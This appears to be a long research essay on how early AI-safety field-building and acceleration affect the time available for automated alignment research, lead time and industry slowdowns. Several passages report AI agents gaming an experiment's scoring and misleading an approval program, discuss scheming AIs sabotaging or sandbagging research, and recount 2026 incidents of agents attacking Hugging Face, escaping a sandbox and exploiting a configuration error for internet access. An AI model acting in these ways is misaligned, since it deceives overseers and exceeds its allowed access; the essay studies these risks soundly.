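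The researchers also tested whether agents benefit from human guidance. They gave 30 runs a human idea as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But all the agents could read the published literature, and they relied heavily on ideas from it. In a single run on sycophancy without the survey of earlier work, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on one published approach.

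In an early test closer to the task developers will face, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is encouraging if the plan is for each generation of AI to align the next, but Sonnet 5 chose its training data using the same auditing tool that the researchers used to score the result. The unfinished model had also already received some alignment training.

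### Work that people have to check

Every fault in the August experiment had a score, so nobody had to judge whether the research was good. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they check only whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they check whether an experiment is sound and a hypothesis fits the data, and in mathematics, whether a proof is correct. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little more than think about it.

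Much alignment research is ordinary science, and Carlsmith is optimistic about automating it. He is less optimistic about automating the conceptual part, because people have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions. Progress in capabilities research is more often measurable with a number, so difficulty in checking results is likely to slow safety research more than capabilities research. In the model above, this has the same effect as putting a smaller share of AIs on safety.

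How much a month of the last stretch is worth can depend heavily on how long people take to check the AI's research. Suppose an AI almost instantly produces a piece of research that would take a person 100 hours. If checking it takes one hour, 1,000 people can keep up with the work of 100,000 researchers. If checking takes ten hours, they can keep up with only 10,000. Four fifths of the AI labour in the example would then be useless, and a month of the last stretch would be worth ten months of the human field's work instead of fifty.

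Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, hoped automated researchers could do thousands of years of work every week. Doing even a thousand years of work in a week means working 52,000 times as fast, so people could do at most 1/52,000 of the work themselves.

When the amount of usable AI labour is limited by how much of it experts can check, each additional expert makes more of it usable. If an expert needs ten hours to check 100 hours of AI work, 100 more experts allow the AIs to do the work of another 1,000 researchers. Over six months that adds 500 researcher-years, on top of the 1,000 researcher-years of work those experts could have done themselves in the previous ten years.

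Losing an early year can then reduce how much automated research the field can use, even if the final months are not shortened. In the earlier example of a field that doubled every two calendar years, a one-year speed-up left it 29% smaller at the end. If the number of people who can check research falls by 29%, so does the amount of AI research the field can use. If 1,000 people could have checked 5,000 researcher-years of AI work in the last six months, 710 people could check only 3,550.

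AI can help with the checking, for example by finding errors that a person then confirms. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far this can go, but he doubts it would let ordinary online workers judge new research in string theory. People can also examine the AI instead of its results, by testing it on problems whose answers they know and trying to predict how it will behave on others. Research could continue while they looked for problems, and they would step in only when they found one.

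All of this is harder if the AI is scheming, which means trying to gain power by deliberately working against its users. It might hide errors in its research or pretend to be unable to do good work. People would then have to look for sabotage as well as mistakes. Cotra does not think this problem is specific to alignment research, because an AI trying to take over would also have reason to do bad work on defences against engineered diseases.

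Chen and colleagues found that agents in the August experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They caught the cheating partly because the agents described it in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that later models may not do this.

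AI agents may also behave worse in large groups than alone. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. The example needs the labour of 50,000 researchers, and testing agents one at a time may not reveal how so many would behave together.

### Steps that cannot all happen at once

Even trustworthy AI researchers need some serial time, and adding copies does not reduce it unless each copy also thinks faster. In a rough 2023 estimate, someone at Open Philanthropy assumed that an AI researcher would think five times as fast as a person and work 24 hours a day instead of eight. It would then do 15 months of human thinking each month, or seven and a half years' worth in six months.

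That might be enough for many problems. But it is less than a third of the 25 years that the longest pieces of work take in Soares's model, so people would have to do most of that work before the last stretch began.

Cotra expects hard theoretical problems to take several leaps, each of which depends on the one before. If 100 AIs work on such a problem, one of them makes the first leap and then all of them start working on the next. Using 100 AIs instead of one makes each leap come sooner but doesn't reduce the number of leaps.

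Experiments also add delays. In the August study, each experiment took about half an hour of training, so the agents could try many ideas in two days. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If an experiment takes a week, only 26 rounds fit in six months, and losing a month removes four rounds, however many AIs are working.

Other preparations, such as the protective equipment factories and vaccine stockpiles Cotra mentioned, take even longer. AI could quickly work out an agreement between the United States and China, but officials would still have to meet and accept it. She thought even the idea of such an agreement needed years to become familiar enough for people to consider it in a crisis. For this kind of work, a year lost in 2016 or 2026 can matter as much as a year lost at the end.

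### Which early work keeps its value

The value of earlier human work depends on whether it adds to what the AIs do or multiplies it. If it adds, losing one of the ten human years in the example is as bad as losing a little over a week of automated research. Suppose instead that the AIs' output is proportional to the understanding people have built up, and that each of the ten years contributed a tenth of it. Losing one year then reduces the AIs' output by a tenth, which is as bad as losing 18 days of automated research. An early year is worth far less than a late one in both cases, but it is worth two and a half times as much under multiplication as under addition.

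Work is most likely to become redundant if it takes people a long time and AI could soon do it quickly and check it easily. One LessWrong writer compared such work to a space probe launched in 2025 that a faster one from 2040 would overtake, and resolved not to begin any large technical project without a reason to do it now. In the writer's example, a project that takes ten people two years would take the AIs less than four hours. The August results suggest that searching for better training methods is close to being this kind of work for faults that already have good benchmarks.

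Past work of that kind made the models of the time safer and produced the literature that the agents read. But losing a year of such work matters less if AI can later repeat it in an afternoon, as long as the AI is trustworthy by then and enough AI is used for safety research.

The benchmarks themselves are worth more, because agents could not work on faults like deception or sycophancy until people had decided what those faults look like in a model and built tests that a model could not easily pass by accident. Chen and colleagues note that new and rare faults have no such tests, so agents have no score to improve. They suggest building tools that predict which faults a new model will have, or that turn a few examples of a fault into a test. Some of this work needs advanced models, but if people leave all of it to the final years, AIs will spend part of that short period without tests to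 guide their research.

Before people hand over much of the research, they also need methods for getting useful work from AIs they do not fully trust. According to Cotra, people without such methods must either check everything, which slows the work down, or rely on the AIs and give them the power to take over. Carlsmith wants to start by automating alignment research that experiments can check, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. If early researchers make it possible to start even a month sooner, without speeding up AI capabilities, they gain 4,200 researcher-years in the example, more than the whole human field does in four years.

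Carlsmith also notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research and few experts to give an AI feedback on its research. A larger and older field would have more of both. This is another way early work could multiply what AI does later.

Early conceptual work is harder to value. Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that without even an incomplete research agenda to give the AIs, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. This matters most if people cannot tell whether that judgement is good. The argument does not depend on transformative AI being far away, because people only need to develop the agenda enough for the AIs to continue it.

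One reader agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing, but thought short timelines probably made such research about ten times less useful. They suggested the time might be better spent on existing systems or policy. Another thought the approach would not work for research meant to change what developers do shortly before transformative AI, because developers would need a safer alternative that was almost ready to use. Nesov replied that AI could help finish such an alternative too.

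The August experiment gives some reason for doubt, because starting from a human idea did not help the agents. But those ideas were for improving scores on existing benchmarks, where the agents could easily see when an idea failed and drop it. When failure is hard to see, a good starting direction matters more, and so does having someone who can tell whether the AIs have followed it.

Early field-building also brought in money, which can later pay for AI labour. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Cotra, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for salaries. She thought that within a few years most of it might pay for AI systems instead, and that the best plan might be to keep billions of dollars ready for crunch time. If so, a donor recruited in 2012 could fund far more research during crunch time than in 2012.

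That depends on whether anyone will sell the labour. A company far ahead of the others might keep its best models to itself, or charge as much for access as it could gain by using the same chips to build a better AI. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when the period began, so she thought outsiders could probably still buy access. She was very unsure how long this would last. She suggested that funders own chips, or shares in companies that make them, so that their money would grow if the price of AI labour rose.

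## Whether early acceleration makes it harder to slow down at the end

The length of the last stretch before transformative AI depends partly on how fast AI has been improving, but developers and governments can also lengthen it by choosing to slow down. In the example with ten doublings, a lasting rise in pace shortened the last three doublings by four and a half months. A developer that could safely wait four and a half months near the end would recover all of that time.

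An early speed-up therefore takes little time from the final years if people can slow down when danger is close. But it may affect how long a slowdown can last, mainly by bringing in competitors.

### How a leader spends its lead

Lead time is how far the leading developer is ahead of the next, which limits how long it can slow down before the other overtakes it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both companies advance at the same pace. If the leader stops improving its models for two months, its lead falls to four months, and if it stops for six months, it has no lead left.

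A six-month lead allows a total delay of six months, however the leader spreads it out. If the leader worked at half speed, for example, it would lose half a month of its lead every month, so it could go on for a year. In that year it would make six months of progress, so it would still reach transformative AI only six months late.

A leader can also lose its lead without slowing down, so a lead it saves for the end may be gone by then. A rival that makes four months of progress every three months, because it can copy methods the leader has already proved, closes a six-month gap in a year and a half. A rival that steals the leader's model closes the gap immediately.

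On the other hand, a rival that depends on copying the leader slows down when the leader does. If it advances at half its usual pace without new results to copy, the leader can stop for a year before losing a six-month lead.

### What extra competitors cost

If an early speed-up brings every company to each stage of AI a year sooner, the gaps between them stay the same. A discovery that one company keeps secret may widen its lead. But a speed-up that attracts new companies tends to narrow the gap between first and second, because with more companies competing, one is more likely to be close behind the leader.

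In a simple model, each company reaches some dangerous level of AI at a random time within the same two years. With *n* companies, the first is on average 24/(*n* + 1) months ahead of the second. The leader could try to get every company to slow down together. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do.

| Companies | Average lead | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
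| 2 | 8 months | 64% |
| 5 | 4 months | 33% |
| 11 | 2 months | 9% |

With five companies instead of two, the leader can wait alone for half as long, and an agreement is half as likely. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because companies influence one another and a government can bind all of them at once.

These four lost months can matter more than the lost early year. On its own, the single jump removes one early year and no late time. If the leader would have used its whole lead at the end, three extra competitors also remove four months of late time. When a late year is worth ten present ones, the total loss rises from one present year to about 4.3. The half-repaid jump gained four present years at the same ratio, but with the extra competitors it gains only about 0.7.

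This loss occurs only if the leader would have used its lead to slow down. If it always intended to race to the end, competitors that narrow its lead don't shorten the final years.

### Slowing now and slowing later

In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman argued that slowing AI down early mostly does not use up the chance to do so later, because government policies that slow dangerous AI now make similar policies more likely in future. He accepted that campaigners sometimes have to choose between working for a slowdown now and preparing for a later one.

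His exception was lead time, because a company that uses up its lead now cannot use it again near the end. So it matters whom a rule binds. One of his examples was a temporary ban on training runs of more than 10^25 operations. Suppose the leader has reached that size and its rival will reach it in six months. During a six-month ban, the leader waits while the rival catches up, so neither has a lead when the ban ends. The world gains six months early on but loses the six months that the leader could have waited at the end.

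Raising the price of computing power would slow all companies by roughly the same amount and preserve the lead, while slowing the spread of ideas would hold back the followers more and increase it. Stein-Perlman thought larger leads also made it easier for the leading companies to coordinate and might reduce racing, although he was unsure how racing works.

His exception also suggests a reason for speeding up. A company could move faster early to build a lead, then use that lead to slow down when time is more valuable. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that although a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic was encouraging others to race to superintelligence,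 and that it could set the same good example from second place.

Whether such a lead is worth building depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a company speeds itself up by three months and later waits for as long as its lead allows. If its rivals don't react, it has exchanged three early months for three late ones. If they speed up by two months, it can wait only one extra month at the end, so the exchange is worthwhile only if late months are worth more than three times as much as early ones. If they speed up by three months or more, the world loses early time without gaining any late time.

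### The case for hurrying first and pausing later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in detail for this order. He divides the time before launch into the period before AGI is ready to deploy and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety to improve at a moderate rate in the first period. Once researchers have the system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for around a year. He expects progress then to return to about its rate in the first period for several years, and finally to become very slow.

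Small changes in the length of the pause would therefore matter more than equally small changes in the period before it. Bostrom summarises his strategy of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In several, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would.

Bostrom's reason for haste in the first period is that about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people who are alive now and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. On those numbers, an immediate launch would lengthen the average life as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below about 97%. Someone who cares only about reducing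 the risk of catastrophe has no reason in this model to shorten the first period, because safety still improves during it. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances.

The strategy also fails if nobody can pause at the end. In Bostrom's joint calculation, one decision-maker chooses the length of both periods, so moving quickly through the first doesn't limit how long the second can last. It would limit the second period if moving quickly attracted competitors. Bostrom recognises that nobody fully controls the timing and that an ideal date may be impossible to achieve.

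Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. Stein-Perlman expected early policies to have the opposite effect. A pause might also drive the work to less scrupulous developers or build up an overhang.

### How long companies waited in 2026

Companies began to slow some of their work in 2026, which gives a first indication of how much time they might add to the final years. In July, OpenAI agents working on a security test went beyond their task and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for two weeks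 the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

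Anthropic paused only part of its work that summer. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency had reported that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training again, this time without a preceding incident. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares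 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

A longer delay earlier in the year had the same effect. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* contrasts the two delays and objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the later one, because nobody else saw the original start date and the company's products kept appearing. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

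Companies can therefore slow down near the end, at least for a few weeks when they have seen something go wrong. OpenAI's second pause came soon after its first, which is weak evidence against Bostrom's worry that an early pause makes people unwilling to pause again. But a new incident prompted the second pause, so it does not show that OpenAI would have paused again without one.

The delays were also short compared with what people might need. A lead of a few months could cover Bostrom's first burst of safety progress, but little of the year of fast progress after it. A one-month lead could not cover even the first burst if the burst lasted more than a month.

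Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this hopelessly inadequate. He imagined six further generations of Claude after AI began to improve itself. The six waits would add up to only 12 weeks, and earlier models could continue the research in the meantime.

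Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, those waits would add up to 12 to 18 months. If the rule applied to every American company, none would lose its lead over another, although they might all lose part of their lead over Chinese developers.

### Slowing everyone down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown. They did not propose a particular delay. They were concerned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

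The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing could slow the leaders while rivals catch up, unless the rules and the jurisdiction cover them too.

In September, Amodei made his own request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors, and that Hugging Face had been attacked. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. No company could provide that much time on its own, because a year or two is several times any American company's lead over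 the next.

The four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This is more agreement than the simple model predicts, but supporting a slowdown is much easier for a company than carrying one out. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

Governments did not offer that help. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later in September, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* that Trump had again ruled out a slowdown. The two countries did agree on a channel for reporting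 AI incidents, which could help them coordinate later but does not slow anyone down.

Without an agreement, how long the US can slow down depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at about six or seven months, or 13 or 14 if Chinese developers could not follow American work. The second figure is based on an estimate that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which would give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also wait for training data to become cheaper and learn which methods have worked.

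ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead over China but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead kept new models private for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them, and the lead might not shrink. The delay would give people more time to test models before release, but it wouldn't slow research inside the companies, so it wouldn't lengthen the final stretch before transformative AI.

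Even if a 13-month lead allowed a 13-month delay, that would cover only the lower part of Amodei's "year or two". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If negotiations failed, he thought it should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

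The group had described such an agreement in July. Their scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposed that the United States and China prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and verify that both complied. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Lawfare that in the scenario superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default and in 2040 with the agreement. The agreement would result from a political decision in about 2028 or 2029 to prevent an intelligence explosion. The authors acknowledged to Axios that Congress was gridlocked and the two countries were rivals. They put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20%, according to an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

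Lead time would matter much less under this plan, because everyone would have to wait. The plan is also meant to let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the most powerful AI. Extra competitors would no longer shorten the delay directly, but governments would have more developers to monitor. According to the paper, governments could manage this because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare.

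A long delay also creates a hardware overhang. Kokotajlo warned that if the agreement collapsed after several years, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began. They would then go through the final stage faster than if nobody had paused. The proposed agreement would therefore commit the countries in advance to destroying data centres built after the deal if it breaks down.

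These arrangements take calendar time, partly because engineers have to develop devices that check how countries use their chips. Speeding up AI early may have made governments take it seriously sooner, but it did not necessarily bring all of this work forward by as much. In July 2026, the employees who signed the letter wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI.

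## Weighing the speed-up caused by early field-building against what it built

People who took part in early field-building, or watched it closely, have estimated how much sooner AGI will arrive because of it. Their estimates range from a few days to more than a decade, partly because some considered a single training method or product, while others considered the whole movement and the companies it helped to create.

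### How concern about AI risk reached the laboratories

Habryka makes the broadest claim, that AI-risk ideas and communities helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* he added that talking about the danger of AGI had mostly made people excited about building it, and that people worried about the danger had produced a very substantial fraction of the progress. He wrote this from his own experience and did not go through the companies' histories.

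A commenter proposed a way that early field-building could have sped up AI. In this account, concern about alignment gave some companies an early start. Their pursuit of AGI, while other companies solved narrow commercial problems, made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models. Their demand then brought forward work on algorithms and hardware.

DeepMind began in 2010, long before the investment race, so it mainly affected early progress. OpenAI affected both early progress and the later race, because it trained ever larger language models when few others did and then released ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, came too late to change early progress much and mainly added a strong competitor to the race. A participant in a later discussion thought Anthropic had caught up with DeepMind and OpenAI, or even overtaken them, partly because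 its staff took superintelligence more seriously.

People disagree about how much those worried about AI risk contributed to OpenAI's progress. Google researchers invented the transformer while doing ordinary language research, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on pre-training language models had nothing to do with alignment. But safety-minded people, including Amodei, helped scale up those models. One critic thought it plausible that nobody would have developed a product like ChatGPT without that scaling. Christiano considered helping to train language models a more serious charge against the safety community than its work on human feedback.

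### Human feedback

Christiano described that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. His manager, Amodei, persuaded him to collect feedback from real people instead of simulating it. A trial with a small language model that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which completed its first language-model project in 2019 and had to create much of the infrastructure for working with these models. After a follow-up paper, a separate team turned the method into something OpenAI could use in its products.

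Christiano saw human feedback as a first step. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would remain once it worked. He wanted to show that it worked and then move on to those problems, for example by having AIs debate each other so that people could judge answers they could not check alone.

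He later said he had misjudged when this next step would become possible. He had expected interesting results from fairly small models, and he was wrong by about a factor of a hundred. He thought the most convincing argument against the work was that alignment researchers could have left human feedback to others and spent those years on methods that already worked at small scale.

The research was done early, but most of any effect it had on AI progress came late, through ChatGPT. Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on human feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI from 2017 to 2020, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

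### How much time ChatGPT cost

Habryka objected that ChatGPT had just shown how valuable human feedback was. He guessed that ChatGPT's success had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Microsoft and Google. He credited at least half of that effect to human feedback. Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab that had set up the method for itself, and he did not count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

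Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He wrote that people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT brought the public reaction forward by about 15 weeks at most. It would have brought AGI forward by less, because building data centres and training researchers also take time.

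The evidence on human feedback was mixed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate its own best-rated answers, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that showed a real but modest improvement. One user who had run small Turing tests found text-davinci-002 unimpressive and ChatGPT much better. Another found ChatGPT roughly as good as text-davinci-003, which came out days before it. These reports suggest that the chat interface alone did not explain the improvement, although OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two davinci models.

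In February 2023, Microsoft released Sydney, a Bing chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users. Habryka had seen a guess that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and he took its failure as evidence that a company could not sell a chatbot trained that way. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, pointing out that even older models without human feedback did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. One commenter suggested that human feedback does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. If companies decide whether to release a product based on its worst answers, Habryka could be right about the commercial effect even though the average improvement was modest.

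Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted an effect of that size and estimated that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra investment lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

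Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into AGI research, and guessed that it would therefore shorten timelines three to five times as much as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than this. In a separate comment, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

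Both calculations start from Habryka's guess about total investment, which another commenter thought was far too high. If the total was $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would have been a 10% increase, and both estimates of the delay would be too low.

Habryka worried more about the new competitors than about the lost weeks. He considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and thought regulation would be harder once both had committed to AI. Christiano also suggested that new entrants might matter more than the change in timelines. Someone replied that very large companies often favour regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford.

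### How many years the whole movement cost

The estimates for the whole movement are much larger because they include the founding of the companies. In the discussion of the office closure, someone recalled Habryka suggesting in conversation that the speed-up was more than a decade. Habryka answered that an average of ten years seemed "quite extreme". He gave about a 3% chance that people close to the rationality community had sped up AGI by more than ten years.

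Another participant wrote that they were very angry about what had happened and thought the expected speed-up was around five years, but gave no calculation. A third had thought people were talking about 10 to 40 years and was surprised that the figure was so low. Someone replied that, unless hardware stopped improving, computing power would become so cheap that somebody would try the methods of 2023 within a decade.

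The commenter who described the mechanism thought the movement had shifted the start of AGI research much more than its end. Without the movement, video games would still have created a market for powerful graphics chips, and other industries would still have paid for better chip manufacturing. As chips got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a larger model, until one of them convinced investors. Progress would then have been very fast, because the hardware already existed. Even if the movement had given AGI research a ten-year head start, which the commenter doubted, a world without it would have reached AGI less than four years later than ours.

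This argument implies that later progress would make up more than six of the ten years. It holds only if progress came mainly from hardware and trial and error. The commenter accepted that if progress had required a long series of ideas, each building on the one before, the late starters would need as long as the real world did. The argument is also weaker if Conjecture is right that the reliance on large language models was a historical accident, because cheap chips alone would not have led anyone to that approach.

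Another argument that the speed-up was small is based on the number of people involved. One contributor to the debate estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Even having 10% more people work directly on capabilities might speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power.

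Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, answered a similar argument from Christiano in 2021. She suggested that if people worried about AI safety are broadly right, they have understood something important about AI that most of the field has missed. That understanding might also let them contribute as much to capabilities as a much larger group of ordinary researchers.

In a later exchange, one person argued that estimates like the 1% are too low because they leave out the founding of AGI laboratories, which was itself capabilities work. With that included, they said, the safety community did a very significant share of the past decade's capabilities work. Someone else agreed about the past but expected newcomers to have a much smaller effect, because few people took AGI seriously in 2008 and many researchers do now. The first person replied that many researchers talk about AGI only because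 it has become acceptable, and that the people who think hardest about advanced AI still do much to show others what to build next.

### A world without the movement

A speculative story on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to the future founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody started those companies. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop language models as ordinary business software. The public hears little about AI until 2025, when models begin to take over back-office work. Nobody trains the models on human preferences, because it is expensive and developers expect customers to deal with bad answers themselves.

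By then, chips are so much better that a model as large as GPT-4 costs millions of dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more, and the companies quietly increase their spending. After a slower start and a much faster finish, they have caught up with one of the faster real-world forecasts by 2027, and safety becomes an urgent subject when it is probably too late.

The author calls the story a caution against assuming that a world without the movement would have had more time, and says none of it is evidence. The quick finish depends partly on an invented event, in which the Dutch company ASML licenses its chip-making technology to other firms and removes a bottleneck in production. Without that event, the slow start might have given that world several more years.

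People have also questioned the assumption that hardware would have improved as quickly anyway. In a discussion about Anthropic's founders, one critic pointed out that the race after ChatGPT had led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips. A defender of the labs agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still thought that starting earlier had slowed the final stage, which they preferred because it gives people longer to work with systems close to AGI. They also acknowledged that someone who expects the solution to come from theory rather than experiments on particular systems has reason to prefer the later start.

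The story removes the safety field along with the companies, which makes the comparison fairer than one that removes only the harm. If someone else would soon have founded similar companies, the movement sped AI up by less. But it may also have achieved less, since other people might have recognised the danger a few years later. A commenter made a similar point about research on human feedback, arguing that if others would have done it anyway, it had no benefit either. The reply was that doing something sooner still matters and is the main effect of most scientific work, a point that applies to harms as well as benefits.

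### How much larger the field has to be

Suppose early field-building brought transformative AI forward and also made the safety field larger. The fifteen-year example shows roughly how much larger the field must be to make up for the lost time. In that example, the field doubles every two years and does about 43,500 researcher-years of work without a speed-up.

If the field grows with the calendar, losing a year reduces the total from 43,500 researcher-years to 30,700. To make up for that, field-building has to make the field about 1.4 times as large in every year as it would otherwise have been. If the field grows with AI, the only loss is the first year's 100 researcher-years, and a field 1.002 times as large makes up for it.

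| Speed-up | Growth by the calendar | Half of each | Growth with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (Christiano's highest figure for ChatGPT) | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 16 weeks (Habryka's highest figure for ChatGPT) | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.006 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.002 |
| 4 years | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 5 years | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.03 |
| 10 years | 39 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The longer speed-ups in the table begin in 2016, when the example has 100 researchers. The two ChatGPT speed-ups begin in 2022, when it has 800, which is why the last column shows a larger loss for 16 weeks than for a whole year.

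If field-building doubled the size of the field, it offsets just under two lost years if the field grows with calendar time, about four if growth depends equally on calendar time and AI progress, and more than ten if the field grows with AI progress. So the harm from a five-year speed-up depends heavily on what drives the field's growth, while almost any successful recruitment makes up for a speed-up of a few weeks.

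If the field grows more slowly, field-building doesn't have to enlarge it as much to offset a given speed-up. At 21% a year, the rate fitted to the technical safety headcount, field-building has to make the field 1.2 times as large to offset a one-year speed-up and 2.9 times as large to offset a five-year one.

Nobody has measured how much larger the field is because of early field-building. One participant in the office discussion, who had helped revive LessWrong after it declined, thought that without its writers, direct effort on the problem would have been about 100 times smaller. A factor of 100 would offset even a ten-year speed-up. But the estimate is more believable for 2015 than for 2026, because ChatGPT would have brought some researchers and governments into the subject anyway.

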